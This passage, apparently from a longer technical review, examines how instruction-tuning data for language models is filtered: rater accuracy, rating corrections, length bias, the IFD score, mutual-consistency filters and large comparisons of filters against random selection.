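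Li and colleagues labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged about 50 of them good. These labels show how often a rater goes wrong. In the table, precision is the share of picked pairs that were good, and recall is the share of good pairs that the rater picked. The counts are calculated from those two figures. The win rates are for models trained on 100 pairs chosen by each rater.

| Rater | Precision | Recall | Pairs picked | Good pairs among them | Win rate |
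|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round model, $M_0$ | 0.44 | 0.09 | about 10 | 4 or 5 | 35.7 |
| Second-round model, $M_1$ | 0.52 | 0.44 | about 42 | 22 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | about 52 | 46 | 41.0 |

$M_0$ missed about 45 of the 50 good pairs. That is a heavy loss compared with training on the full pool, but not compared with a random subset, since 10 random pairs would include only two good ones. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the pool is good and a filter accepts a share $r$ of the good pairs and $f$ of the bad ones, the good share of its selection is

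$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)},$$

which is higher than $\pi$ whenever $r$ is higher than $f$. $M_0$ accepted 9% of the good pairs and about 3% of the bad ones. At those rates, 16,800 pairs selected from a pool like this would include about 7,400 good ones, against 3,400 in a random draw. Even a rater this poor should therefore beat random selection, if "good" on the expert's label means useful for training.

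With only about 10 picks, the true precision of $M_0$ could be anywhere from 20%, which is no better than chance, to 70%. The win rates don't show whether $M_0$ picks better than chance either, because Li and colleagues list no result for 100 random pairs to compare them with.

Stronger raters make fewer mistakes. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat performed better at most training-set sizes when fine-tuned on data filtered by the large model DeepSeek-V3 than on randomly selected data, though random selection occasionally matched it at intermediate sizes. A low-compute classifier that uses a small model's internal activations did about as well as DeepSeek-V3.

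### The explanation in the MAIN paper

Yang and colleagues blame their poor result on the rating model, because its training on seed pairs did not reward it for recognising whether a response fits its instruction.

This is plausible because the seed pairs are all meant to be good examples, so the training included no mismatched pairs and no low ratings. The mutual filter, by contrast, uses the forward model for a task close to the one it was trained on, predicting a response from an instruction.

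But Yang and colleagues assert this explanation without testing it. One test would be to hand-label a few hundred pairs and see whether the rater misses mismatches more often than other faults. Another would be to train the rater on sound pairs and on pairs with swapped responses, then check whether the data it filters produces a better model.

Results with other raters suggest that a rater doesn't need a special training objective. ChatGPT had no such training either, yet the pairs it selected for AlpaGasus beat a random subset. When Chen and colleagues used Claude 2 as the rater, the pairs it selected, about 8,000, produced a better model than 8,000 random pairs did. That model also beat one trained on all 52,000 pairs on three of four test sets.

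### Correcting the ratings

Some rating errors are systematic. In an example from Pang and colleagues, a user asks which part of Donald Trump was injured by a gunshot in 2024, and the assistant answers that he has not been shot. GPT-4 rated the pair 5 and a person rated it 1, because the shot hit Trump's ear. A model whose training data ended before the shooting could make the same mistake on every pair about the shooting, so averaging several of its ratings would not correct it.

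Pang and colleagues tested their correction, which uses the ratings of similar pairs, on a pool of 300,000 pairs. They selected 10,000 pairs in several ways, trained Llama 3.1 8B on each selection and averaged its scores on five tests of knowledge, truthfulness, reasoning and multilingual question answering. The model averaged 57.4 when trained on a random selection and 57.7 when trained on the full pool.

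| Selection rule | Llama 3.1 8B as rater | Mistral 7B as rater | GPT-4o-mini as rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | 58.1 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| DEITA | 56.6 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Rating, then rarity | 59.2 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Corrected rating, then rarity | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.4 |

Only one of the 12 filters did worse than no filter. It combined DEITA's selection rule with ratings from Llama, the least consistent of the three raters. With GPT-4o-mini's ratings, the same rule scored 3.1 points higher. Pang and colleagues used their own ratings in place of DEITA's trained scorers, so this result is not evidence against the original DEITA.

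The correction added between 0.4 and 1.2 points. When Pang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o-mini's ratings, it also raised the average scores for the other two rules, by 0.9 and 1.4 points on Llama and by 0.2 and 1.5 on Mistral. Results on individual tests were less consistent. With the AlpaGasus rule on Llama, the correction raised the truthfulness score from 42.6 to 48.2 but lowered the school maths score from 66.0 to 61.5. The filtered models' maths scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a standard error of more than 3 points. The correction probably works, since every average rose, but its effect is small.

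Pang and colleagues also report that the ratings became more consistent. Llama's rating of a pair was within one point of its two nearest neighbours' ratings, on average, in 58% of cases before the correction and 79% afterwards. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method changes ratings that differ from their neighbours' ratings. When most pairs have a rating of 3, the correction also tends to lower the ratings of good but unusual pairs to 3, so Pang and colleagues had to limit how many ratings it changes.

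### Losing a whole type of task

Even perfectly accurate ratings can produce a bad training set, because a filter that scores pairs one at a time ignores what else it has kept. In an example with invented figures, a filter keeps 2,000 pairs from a pool of 10,000 that contains three types of task, including unit conversions. The rating model gives unit conversions a middling score because they are short and plain, so none of them reaches the cut-off.

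| Task | Pool | Random subset | Filtered subset | Success after random | Success after filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 6,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 60% | 62% |
| Letters | 3,000 | 600 | 600 | 60% | 62% |
| Unit conversions | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 70% | 40% |
| All tasks | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 61% | 59.8% |
| Average quality | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 | | |

The filter raises average quality from 3.5 to 4.2 and improves the model on 90% of the test prompts, but the overall result falls by 1.2 points. The gain on the other tasks would have to be at least 3.3 points, instead of 2, to make up for the lost conversions.

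Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured this kind of loss without needing task labels. They turned each training example into an embedding and grouped the embeddings into clusters. They then compared each cluster's share of the full pool, $P_j$, with its share of the selected subset, $Q_j$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \frac{P_j + Q_j}{2}.$$

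The result is 0 if the shares are identical and about 0.69 if the two sets have no cluster in common. If each task in the example is one cluster, the result for the filtered subset is only 0.037. The divergence can therefore be low even when a small task is lost, so the retention rate of each task type is worth checking as well.

Pandia and colleagues selected data for three multiple-choice datasets using five scores that measure how difficult an example is for the model. Random selection always had the lowest average divergence from the pool and was often the most accurate method. Across methods and subset sizes, higher divergence went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Subset size explains part of this, because a larger subset is both closer to the pool and better for training. Pandia and colleagues say that their results do not establish causation. The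 scores also measure difficulty rather than quality, although DEITA's complexity score is related to difficulty.

Selecting examples by score can give much worse results than choosing them at random. Researchers trained OLMo 2 7B on 500 examples chosen from 50,000 in Tulu-3, a mixed dataset. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, the model scored 47.4 with random examples, 11.5 with those that were hardest for it to predict, and 7.5 with those on which its confidence varied most during training. With 2,500 examples, it scored between 47 and 50 under all three selection methods.

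To fix this, Pandia and colleagues chose one example at random from each cluster. This beat random selection on MMLU at all five dataset sizes they list, but on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it did so only with 5,000 examples or more. Choosing the hardest example from each cluster instead did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

In AlpaGasus, the best-known case of a lost task type, the filter discarded a disproportionate number of coding pairs, but there is no good evidence that this harmed the model's coding. The filter kept 85 coding pairs, while a random subset as large as the filtered set would have had about 127. Chen and colleagues blame this loss for weak coding results on a set of chat prompts, where their model matched or beat the full-pool model on 22 of 29 skills. On HumanEval, the filtered 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.20%, against 11.59%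 for the random subset and 11.69% for the full pool. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the lead over the random subset is one problem.

### Length and familiar style

Short answers can get low ratings even when they are correct. In Pang and colleagues' data, two pairs contain a question about the colour of Mars. GPT-4o-mini gave "Rusty Red" a 2, and gave a 5 to a full sentence explaining that Mars is called the Red Planet because of its reddish colour. The rating criteria are rarity, complexity and informativeness, but not correctness. Filtering on these ratings could leave a model with few examples of the brief answers many users want.

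Not every rater gives longer pairs higher scores. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) looked up ChatGPT's accuracy ratings for the 1,000 longest pairs in Alpaca. Most had a rating of 3.5, and hardly any were among the 1,000 highest rated. In Evol-Instruct, a collection in which a model has made the instructions more complex, the 1,000 longest pairs produced a better model than the 1,000 highest rated, with both GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges.

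The same model can favour long answers as a judge but not as a rater. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the judges' preference to longer responses containing more information. A filter that selects accurate but shorter responses may therefore look worse than it is if the win rate is not corrected for length.

The preference for longer answers may be weaker in newer judges. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared scores from a panel of models with human scores for answers to questions about code. The gap between model and human scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with answer length, so length explained about 3% of the variation in the gap. The models were stricter than people overall, but less so on long answers than on short ones.

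Familiar style is harder to separate from quality. Instructions in Li and colleagues' pool averaged 352 characters overall, 206 in pairs rated at least 4, and 115 in pairs rated at least 4.5, which is close to the seed data's average of 148. Short instructions may simply be clearer. But the raters were trained on the seed pairs, and the rubric rewards responses that sound like an assistant's, so the filter may also have favoured pairs that resemble the seeds. Such pairs add little if the training set already includes the seed data.

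### What the trained model still has to learn

A rating describes a pair, but the pair's value also depends on the model trained on it. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of the educational value of code samples, from 1 to 5, with separate estimates of how much each sample helped the trained model on particular tasks. On most tasks, the estimated benefit tended to fall as the rating rose from 1 to 4. On a set of Java problems it rose, but the differences were tiny. These samples were for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from ordinary text, so the result may not hold for instruction pairs.

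More direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose GRAPE method chooses the response that has the highest probability under the model about to be trained. They collected 350,400 instructions from the Tulu-3 and OLMo 2 training data, each with at least two different responses, and trained three models on responses chosen in different ways. The table gives the average of six scores for chat, knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.

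| Responses used | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

The paper's own table labels the first row "Highest", but its list of baselines makes clear that this must be the lowest-probability condition.

The instructions are the same in the first three rows, so a loss of task types can't explain the differences. Models trained on the least probable responses scored 2.0 to 3.5 points lower than models trained on random ones. A rating model that gives higher scores to responses unlike the trained model's own writing could therefore do worse than random selection, even if every response it selected was correct.

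A filter that always preferred the most capable model's responses could do worse than no filter. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiment on reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher when fine-tuned on responses from Llama 3.1 405B than on the original dataset (38.8 against 36.8). The same responses made no difference to Mistral 7B and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score (42.9 against 45.1).

GRAPE also helped when all the candidate responses came from one model, but length may account for much of that gain. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10 responses per instruction from Qwen2.5-72B and trained Mistral 7B on the most probable response to each. Compared with training on an existing dataset of Qwen2.5-72B responses, this raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate by 8.8 points but the length-corrected win rate by only 2.3.

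Choosing responses by how well they fit the model being trained has limits. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on solutions written by an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, and average scores were 4 to 7 points lower than with the original data. They attribute the drop to a lack of diversity in the solutions. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (2024) adds that simple, low-quality responses could also fit a model very well. The paper therefore takes the average score from a reward model and lowers it according to the base model's loss on the responses. It uses the result to choose which model should write the responses, not to filter individual pairs.

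### Selecting too strictly on a noisy score

A stricter cut-off makes systematic rating errors worse. Suppose a pair's rating is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its usefulness for training and $e$ is the rater's error. Both are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 3. The expected usefulness of a pair with rating $s$ is then

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{1}{1+3}\,s = \frac{s}{4}.$$

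A pair with a rating of 4, two standard deviations above the average, has an expected usefulness of 1. The other 3 points are error. If the error is random, it does no harm, and a stricter cut-off still selects pairs that are more useful on average. But if the error comes from a constant preference, such as one for polished prose, the top pairs will tend to share that trait, and they will stand out for it much more than for usefulness. Keeping 2% of pairs instead of 20% makes the selection more extreme in both polish and usefulness.

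Pang and colleagues' smallest training sets may be an example. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.5 before fine-tuning. It scored 4.4 after training on the top 1,000 pairs by corrected Llama ratings, and 45.4 after training on the top 10,000. Size alone probably didn't cause the drop, because the model scored 32.1 after training on 1,000 pairs curated by people. But the test counted only exact matches, so the selected pairs may have taught the model a different answer format instead of making it less truthful. A random 1,000 pairs would have been a useful comparison.

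Strict selection can also work well. Chen and colleagues got a better model with a cut-off of 4.5 than with one of 4.0. But models trained on random samples of 3,000 or 6,000 of the pairs that passed did worse than the model trained on all 9,229.

A simple precaution is to choose part of the training set at random. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared training sets containing only top-scoring examples with sets that were half top-scoring and half random. Its scores estimate the benefit of adding an example to a random training set, so they are less reliable the more the selected set differs from a random one. The mixed sets gave a lower test loss in three of five instruction-tuning setups, and the top-scoring sets did better in the other two.

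## Where mutual-consistency filters go wrong

A mutual filter keeps the responses that a model predicts best, but a response can be predictable for reasons that have nothing to do with its instruction. Let $L(R)$ be the average loss per token when the model sees only the earlier tokens of the response and no instruction. Then

$$L(R \mid I) = L(R) - \big[L(R) - L(R \mid I)\big].$$

The bracketed term is how much the instruction lowers the loss on the response. A pair can have a low loss because this reduction is large or because $L(R)$, the loss without the instruction, was already low. Only the reduction measures how well the instruction and response fit, and MAIN's filter doesn't separate it from $L(R)$.

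### Easy, generic and copied responses

Web pages are full of cookie notices, licence terms and stock phrases that appear thousands of times in pretraining data. Suppose adding the instruction lowers the loss on a stock reply from 0.42 to 0.40, and the loss on a good short story from 2.50 to 2.20. The reduction is fifteen times as large for the story, yet a mutual-consistency filter ranks the stock reply far above the story.

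Ordinary responses also contain many tokens that barely depend on the instruction. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, give the example of a response that mentions a famous scientist called "Albert", where the next token will be "Einstein" whatever the question was. They measured how much the instruction changed the log-probability of each response token in Alpaca-GPT4, which combines Alpaca's instructions with responses from GPT-4. The change was at most 0.01 for about 22% of the tokens when scored with GPT-2, and for about 28% with two much larger models. These tokens carry almost no information about fit, but they count as much as any others in the average loss.

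Copying also lowers the loss. If the instruction is to correct the commas in a sentence, nearly every token of the response already appears in the instruction, so the loss will be low even if the commas are still wrong. In instruction backtranslation, the reverse model writes the instruction from the passage, so it can copy parts of the passage into the instruction. In the extreme case, the instruction would be "Repeat this text" followed by the whole passage. The loss would be close to zero, but few users ask for that. Counting how many of the response's phrases appear in the instruction would catch the worst cases.

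Mutual-consistency filters can also reject good responses to open-ended requests. A good story has a high loss because thousands of other stories would have answered the request equally well. Yang and colleagues write that pairs in science and maths pass their consistency check more often, though they give no pass rates. A strict filter could therefore remove most of the stories, opinions and personal advice from a dataset. MMLU would not reveal this gap because all its questions are multiple choice.

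### Errors that the two models share

MAIN's forward and reverse models share a base model and seed pairs, and they train on each other's output. If one learns a wrong association, the other probably does too. Suppose both have learned to associate lists of symptoms with questions about treatment. The reverse model writes "How do I treat this?" for a passage that only lists symptoms. The forward model assigns the passage a high probability as an answer, so the pair passes the filter.

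Even a moderate overlap in errors weakens the filter considerably. Suppose the reverse model writes a bad instruction for 20 of 100 texts, and the forward model catches 90% of these when its errors are independent. If all the good pairs pass, 2 of the remaining 82 pairs are bad, or about 2%. Now suppose the forward model shares half of the errors and catches none of those, but still catches 90% of the rest. Then 11 of the remaining 91 pairs are bad, or about 12%.

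More rounds of mutual training could make this worse. Yang and colleagues write that too many rounds reinforce "suboptimal patterns", but don't identify any.

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* uses no seed pairs, which avoids the biases of a small seed set. But its two models share a base model and each generates training data for the other, so an error that both make consistently can survive the filter. The method from Lee and Liang has the same weakness because a single model does every step.

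Scoring the pairs with an unrelated model should help, though perhaps less than hoped. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how different models rank the same pairs by perplexity. (This is not the Li group that introduced instruction backtranslation.) The rankings from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama-2-7B had correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 on three datasets. The paper suggests that small and large models agree because they learned from similar text. If so, models from different developers could also share errors that are common in that text.

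### Instruction-Following Difficulty

One way to remove the effect of easy text is to compare the loss with and without the instruction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, do this with the Instruction-Following Difficulty score, or IFD:

$$\text{IFD}(I,R) = \frac{L(R \mid I)}{L(R)}.$$

In the Louvre example, the average loss of "In central Paris" was 0.77 when the question was included. Suppose that without the question the three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. Their losses are then 2.30, 3.00 and 2.30, which average 2.53. The IFD is 0.77 / 2.53 = 0.30, so including the question lowers the average loss by 70%.

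Under a mutual filter, a low IFD would count as a sign of good fit. *From Quantity to Quality* instead keeps the pairs with the highest IFD, after discarding those above 1, where the instruction makes the response harder to predict. The table applies both rules to six pairs with invented losses.

| Pair | Loss with instruction | Loss without | IFD | Rank, mutual filter | Rank, IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
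| Request to correct commas, corrected sentence | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.07 | 1 | 5 |
| Any question, stock reply | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 |
| "Where is the Louvre?", "In central Paris" | 0.77 | 2.53 | 0.30 | 3 | 4 |
| "Make it better", museum opening hours | 1.90 | 1.88 | 1.01 | 4 | discarded |
| Request for a story, good story | 2.20 | 2.50 | 0.88 | 5 | 2 (tied) |
| "Where is the Prado?", "In central Paris" | 2.23 | 2.53 | 0.88 | 6 | 2 (tied) |

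The mutual filter and IFD rank the corrected sentence, the Louvre answer and the story in opposite orders. Both rank the stock reply near the top, the mutual filter because the reply is easy and IFD because the instruction hardly matters.

The Prado row shows a serious weakness of IFD. The wrong answer scores the same as the good story and much higher than the correct answer about the Louvre. An instruction may give little help in predicting a response because the task is open-ended or because the response doesn't answer it, and the score is high in both cases. The cut-off at 1 is supposed to remove mismatches, but "Where is the Prado?" still makes "In" and "central" more likely, so the pair passes. The wine pair would probably pass too, since a question about red wine makes the words "red wine" easier to predict.

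*From Quantity to Quality* itself notes that the loss is typically lower with the instruction than without it. A cut-off at 1 will therefore miss many mismatches, but it is still used. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for Verilog, a language for describing circuits, calls 1 a natural boundary between well-aligned and misaligned pairs. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) also discards pairs at or above 1, then keeps the top tenth of the rest, which would include mismatches that narrowly pass the cut-off.

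*Superfiltering* changed the definition from a ratio of losses to a ratio of perplexities:

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{PPL}}(I,R) = \frac{e^{L(R \mid I)}}{e^{L(R)}} = e^{L(R \mid I) - L(R)}.$$

The loss-ratio and perplexity-ratio versions of IFD fall below 1 for the same pairs, but they can rank those pairs differently. If an instruction lowers the loss from 0.4 to 0.2, the ratio of losses is 0.50 and the ratio of perplexities is 0.82. If it lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.0, the ratios are 0.67 and 0.37. The second pair scores higher on the loss ratio, but the first scores higher on the perplexity ratio. Anyone who reports results with IFD should state which version they used.

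The perplexity version also has a simple interpretation. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$L(R) - L(R \mid I) = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p(R \mid I)}{p(R)},$$

which is the pointwise mutual information of the instruction and response, divided by the response's length. It measures how much more likely the response becomes once the instruction is known. Keeping the highest IFD scores below 1 means keeping the pairs with the weakest positive connection per token. That is almost the reverse of MAIN's hypothesis, in which a strong connection makes a good pair.

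### Does choosing weakly connected pairs work?

The argument for keeping high-IFD pairs is that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, so it has little left to learn from a pair if the instruction makes the response easy to predict before fine-tuning. In Alpaca, the 5% of pairs with the highest IFD mostly ask the model to write stories, generate lists or explain concepts, while the lowest 5% mostly ask it to rewrite, edit or classify sentences.

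*From Quantity to Quality* tested the opposite choice by training LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca pairs with the lowest IFD, which produced the worst model of all the selection methods. Choosing the pairs with the highest $L(R \mid I)$ also produced models well behind the official Alpaca, so it is not enough to select responses that are hard to predict. The low-IFD result is a reason for caution about mutual filters, but it doesn't refute them, because most Alpaca pairs already fit together reasonably well. MAIN's pool contains newly written instructions for web text and probably has many more mismatches.

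*Superfiltering* used GPT-2 to calculate IFD and trained Llama-2-7B on the selected Alpaca pairs. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 218 test prompts with those of a model trained on the full pool. The score is 1 plus the difference between wins and losses divided by the number of prompts, so a score above 1 means the smaller training set did better.

| How the pairs were chosen | 5% of pool | 10% | 15% |
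|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| By perplexity | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
| By IFD from GPT-2 | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| By IFD from Llama-2-7B | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

Each score has a standard error of at most about 0.07. GPT-2's selection beat random selection by roughly two standard errors at 5% and 15%, and Llama's selection beat it by more. The perplexity result is dramatic but hard to use, because the paper doesn't state whether this rule kept the highest or the lowest values. If it kept the lowest, the rule was close to MAIN's with an averaged loss, but if it kept the highest, the result repeats the earlier finding about hard responses.

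GPT-2 scored the pool in 8 minutes, compared with 161 for Llama-2-7B. On Alpaca, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 over the whole pool, but only 28% of their top 5% overlapped. A strict filter keeps only the top pairs, so a high correlation over the whole pool doesn't guarantee that two models will select similar data.

Length could explain part of IFD's success, since stories and essays are longer than edited sentences. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* used AlpacaEval 2.0 to compare models trained on the top tenth of pairs by IFD with models trained on the full pool. One of the four comparisons repeats another model's full-pool figures, apparently by mistake. In the other three, the IFD model had the higher win rate. After correction for length, it was ahead once (14.9% against 13.2%) and behind twice (12.8% against 14.8%, and 9.9% against 10.8%). All these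 differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give a reason to check the length of the selected responses.

The same paper tested whether difficult pairs are also useful examples in a prompt. It placed each pair before related instructions and measured how much this lowered their IFD. On Alpaca-GPT4, only 10.1% of the top tenth by IFD were also in the top tenth by this measure of influence, which is the overlap expected by chance. On WizardLM, a collection with more complex instructions, the overlap was 14.4%. Over the full lists, the rank correlations were 0.39 and 0.26 respectively. Both are positive, although the abstract calls the relationship negative. Difficulty therefore predicts influence to some extent, but not among the highest-ranked pairs.

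IFD can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of a pair. When Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean" in an instruction about four numbers, the score dropped sharply. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that the mean IFD rose from 0.642 to 0.682 after a model refined the instructions, although better instructions might be expected to give more help and so lower the score. The paper treats IFD as a measure of difficulty and uses the rise to check that refinement hadn't simply made the tasks easier. However, the score alone doesn't distinguish harder tasks from less helpful instructions.

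To reduce these problems, Fu and colleagues count only the tokens whose probability the instruction changes most. They rank all response tokens in the dataset by the size of this change and keep, for example, the top 75%. This would remove most of the "Einstein" tokens. They also add small random changes to each pair's token embeddings, recalculate the score, and prefer pairs whose scores stay high and stable. Models trained on the 5% of the data selected this way scored up to 5.48 points higher on average across eight tests than models trained on the full pool. The printed formula would divide by zero for a response with no tokens left, so an implementer must decide how to handle that case.

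### Response length and prompt-response similarity

A score intended to measure fit may work only because it happens to select pairs with longer answers. Necula and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by comparing four simple measures:

- **Length:** the number of tokens in the whole example.
- **Response ratio:** the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
- **Semantic density:** how rare the response's tokens are on average.
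- **Alignment:** the cosine similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on samples from two datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN. This took 48 training runs, covering two models, two datasets, four measures, and a low, middle and high group for each measure. A measure did well if its top group gave the lowest perplexity on validation data. For Natural Instructions, the validation data came from tasks not used in training.

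While response ratio was a reliable predictor on both datasets, alignment looked promising only on Natural Instructions. On FLAN, the middle alignment group did best. The distribution of high-ratio examples suggests why:

| Alignment group | Share of high-ratio examples, Natural Instructions | Share, FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.9% | 30.9% |
| Middle | 32.4% | 49.2% |
| High | 48.7% | 20.0% |

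In both datasets, the best alignment group was the one with the most high-ratio examples. To find out which measure mattered more, Necula and colleagues removed the high-ratio examples and divided the rest by alignment again. They also removed the high-alignment examples and divided the rest by response ratio. The two tests took 24 more runs. For Qwen on FLAN, the middle alignment group lost its advantage once the high-ratio examples were gone. Removing the high-alignment examples barely changed the results for response ratio.

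On FLAN, the top group for semantic density contained 52.5% of the high-ratio examples but didn't have the lowest perplexity. The paper acknowledges that overlap with response ratio can't explain this result.

The groups for each measure contained about equal numbers of tokens, which also gave the high-ratio groups an advantage because a model learns mainly from response tokens. On FLAN, the median high-ratio example has 44 prompt tokens and 24.5 response tokens, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the other two groups. Going by these medians, responses make up about 36% of the tokens in the high-ratio group and less than 3% in the others, so the same token budget gave the model more than ten times as many response tokens to learn from. This saves money for anyone who pays by the token, but it doesn't show that a high-ratio example contains a better answer.

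All the runs used one random seed and a 10% sample of the training data, so the results describe early training and may not hold for longer runs. Claude Sonnet 5 also graded the models' answers to 100 validation prompts per comparison, but the confidence intervals for the groups overlapped heavily. The main evidence is therefore perplexity, which doesn't directly measure whether the answers are right.

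The experiment also did not test a mutual filter. Alignment compares embeddings from a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and no model predicts or regenerates either half. A forward model could easily predict the correct label "Positive" for a long restaurant review, but the label's embedding may not be very similar to the review's. The wine pair could get a high similarity because both halves are about red wine. The answers were also much shorter than the web passages in MAIN, with a median of 9 tokens even in the high-ratio group of Natural Instructions.

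## Whether filtered subsets beat random ones in larger tests

Most results so far come from papers that each tested a new filter on pools chosen for that paper. A fairer test runs many filters on the same pools and compares each with random subsets of equal size. In such comparisons, several filters beat random selection on pools of up to about 100,000 pairs. On larger pools that mix many sources, most filters do no better than random selection, and some do much worse.

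### Two studies from 2024

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, compared four filters: AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and a rule that keeps the longest responses. They used these filters to select up to 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: Dolly (15,000 pairs), Alpaca (52,000), a sample of the FLAN collection (88,000) and Evol-Instruct (196,000). They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the selected pairs and compared the results with those from three random subsets of the same size.

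On length-corrected AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat the random subsets consistently, and it lost nearly 15% of its lead when the selection grew from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. On Dolly, IFD was the best filter at 5,000 pairs and the worst at 10,000. Chance may explain part of this reversal, because the researchers used only 300 of AlpacaEval's prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of almost 3 points. Also, a filter and a random draw that each take 10,000 of Dolly's 15,000 pairs will share about 6,700 of them, so the two training sets are mostly the same.

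The ranking also changed with the test. Random selection came last on MMLU alone but was competitive on an average that included more tasks. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which response follows an instruction, the full pool beat every subset. With larger selections, the filters that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do worse on IFEval.

Diddee and Ippolito also drew random subsets from the pairs that no filter had chosen. In most tests these did worse than every filtered subset, so the filters seem to find useful pairs. But an ordinary random subset also contains some of those pairs, and that was often enough for it to match the filtered subsets.

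Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, subtitled their paper "Random Selection is Almost All You Need". They used two much larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million pairs from 16 sources, and 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a record of people using ChatGPT. From each pool they selected 10,000 examples with six filters that need no stronger outside model:

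- **LESS** keeps pairs that would change the model in the same direction as a set of target examples.
- **IFD** keeps pairs whose instruction gives little help in predicting the response.
- **SelectIT** has the model rate each pair and adjusts the rating for the model's confidence.
- **Cross-entropy** keeps the pairs with the highest loss.
- **DiverseEvol** repeatedly adds the pairs least like those already chosen.
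- **ZIP** looks for pairs that compress poorly together, which means they repeat little.

The table gives the average of six scores for reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. For random selection, it gives the mean and range of five draws.

| Training data | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |
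| Random | 58.1 (57.0–59.3) | 53.0 (51.6–54.0) | 59.2 (58.5–59.6) | 53.4 (52.8–54.4) |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |

Of the 24 filtered results, five are better than all five random draws and ten are worse than all five. If filtering were no different from random selection, each result would have a one-in-six chance of being better than all five draws and the same chance of being worse, so we would expect about four results in each group. The number of better results is close to that, but the number of worse results is more than twice as high.

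Some of the losses reflect how the researchers had to adapt the filters. LESS is meant to select data for a particular task, but here they used 1,000 random pairs from the pool as its target examples.

Xia and colleagues argue that diversity matters more than quality in pools this large. To test this, they grouped the OpenHermes pairs into clusters and took the highest-scoring pairs from each. This raised the cross-entropy filter's average by 3.2 points on Qwen and 4.9 on Llama, mostly because its maths scores recovered. The other filters' averages changed less, and none of the eight clustered results reached the average for random subsets.

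With selection by length within clusters, Llama averaged 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, higher than with any random draw, while Qwen stayed near its random average. Longer examples also contain more tokens to learn from, and Xia and colleagues did not test random subsets with the same number of tokens.

### Pools with millions of pairs

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used a larger pool of 5.8 million pairs. They gathered the source datasets of Tulu 2, an openly published training mix, without the usual reduction in size. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores on seven tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning, coding, question answering and chat.

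The first two columns below show results for sets of 10,000 pairs, with a separate set selected for each test. The last column shows results for a single set of 326,000 pairs used for all seven tests.

| Selection rule | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
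| Middle loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
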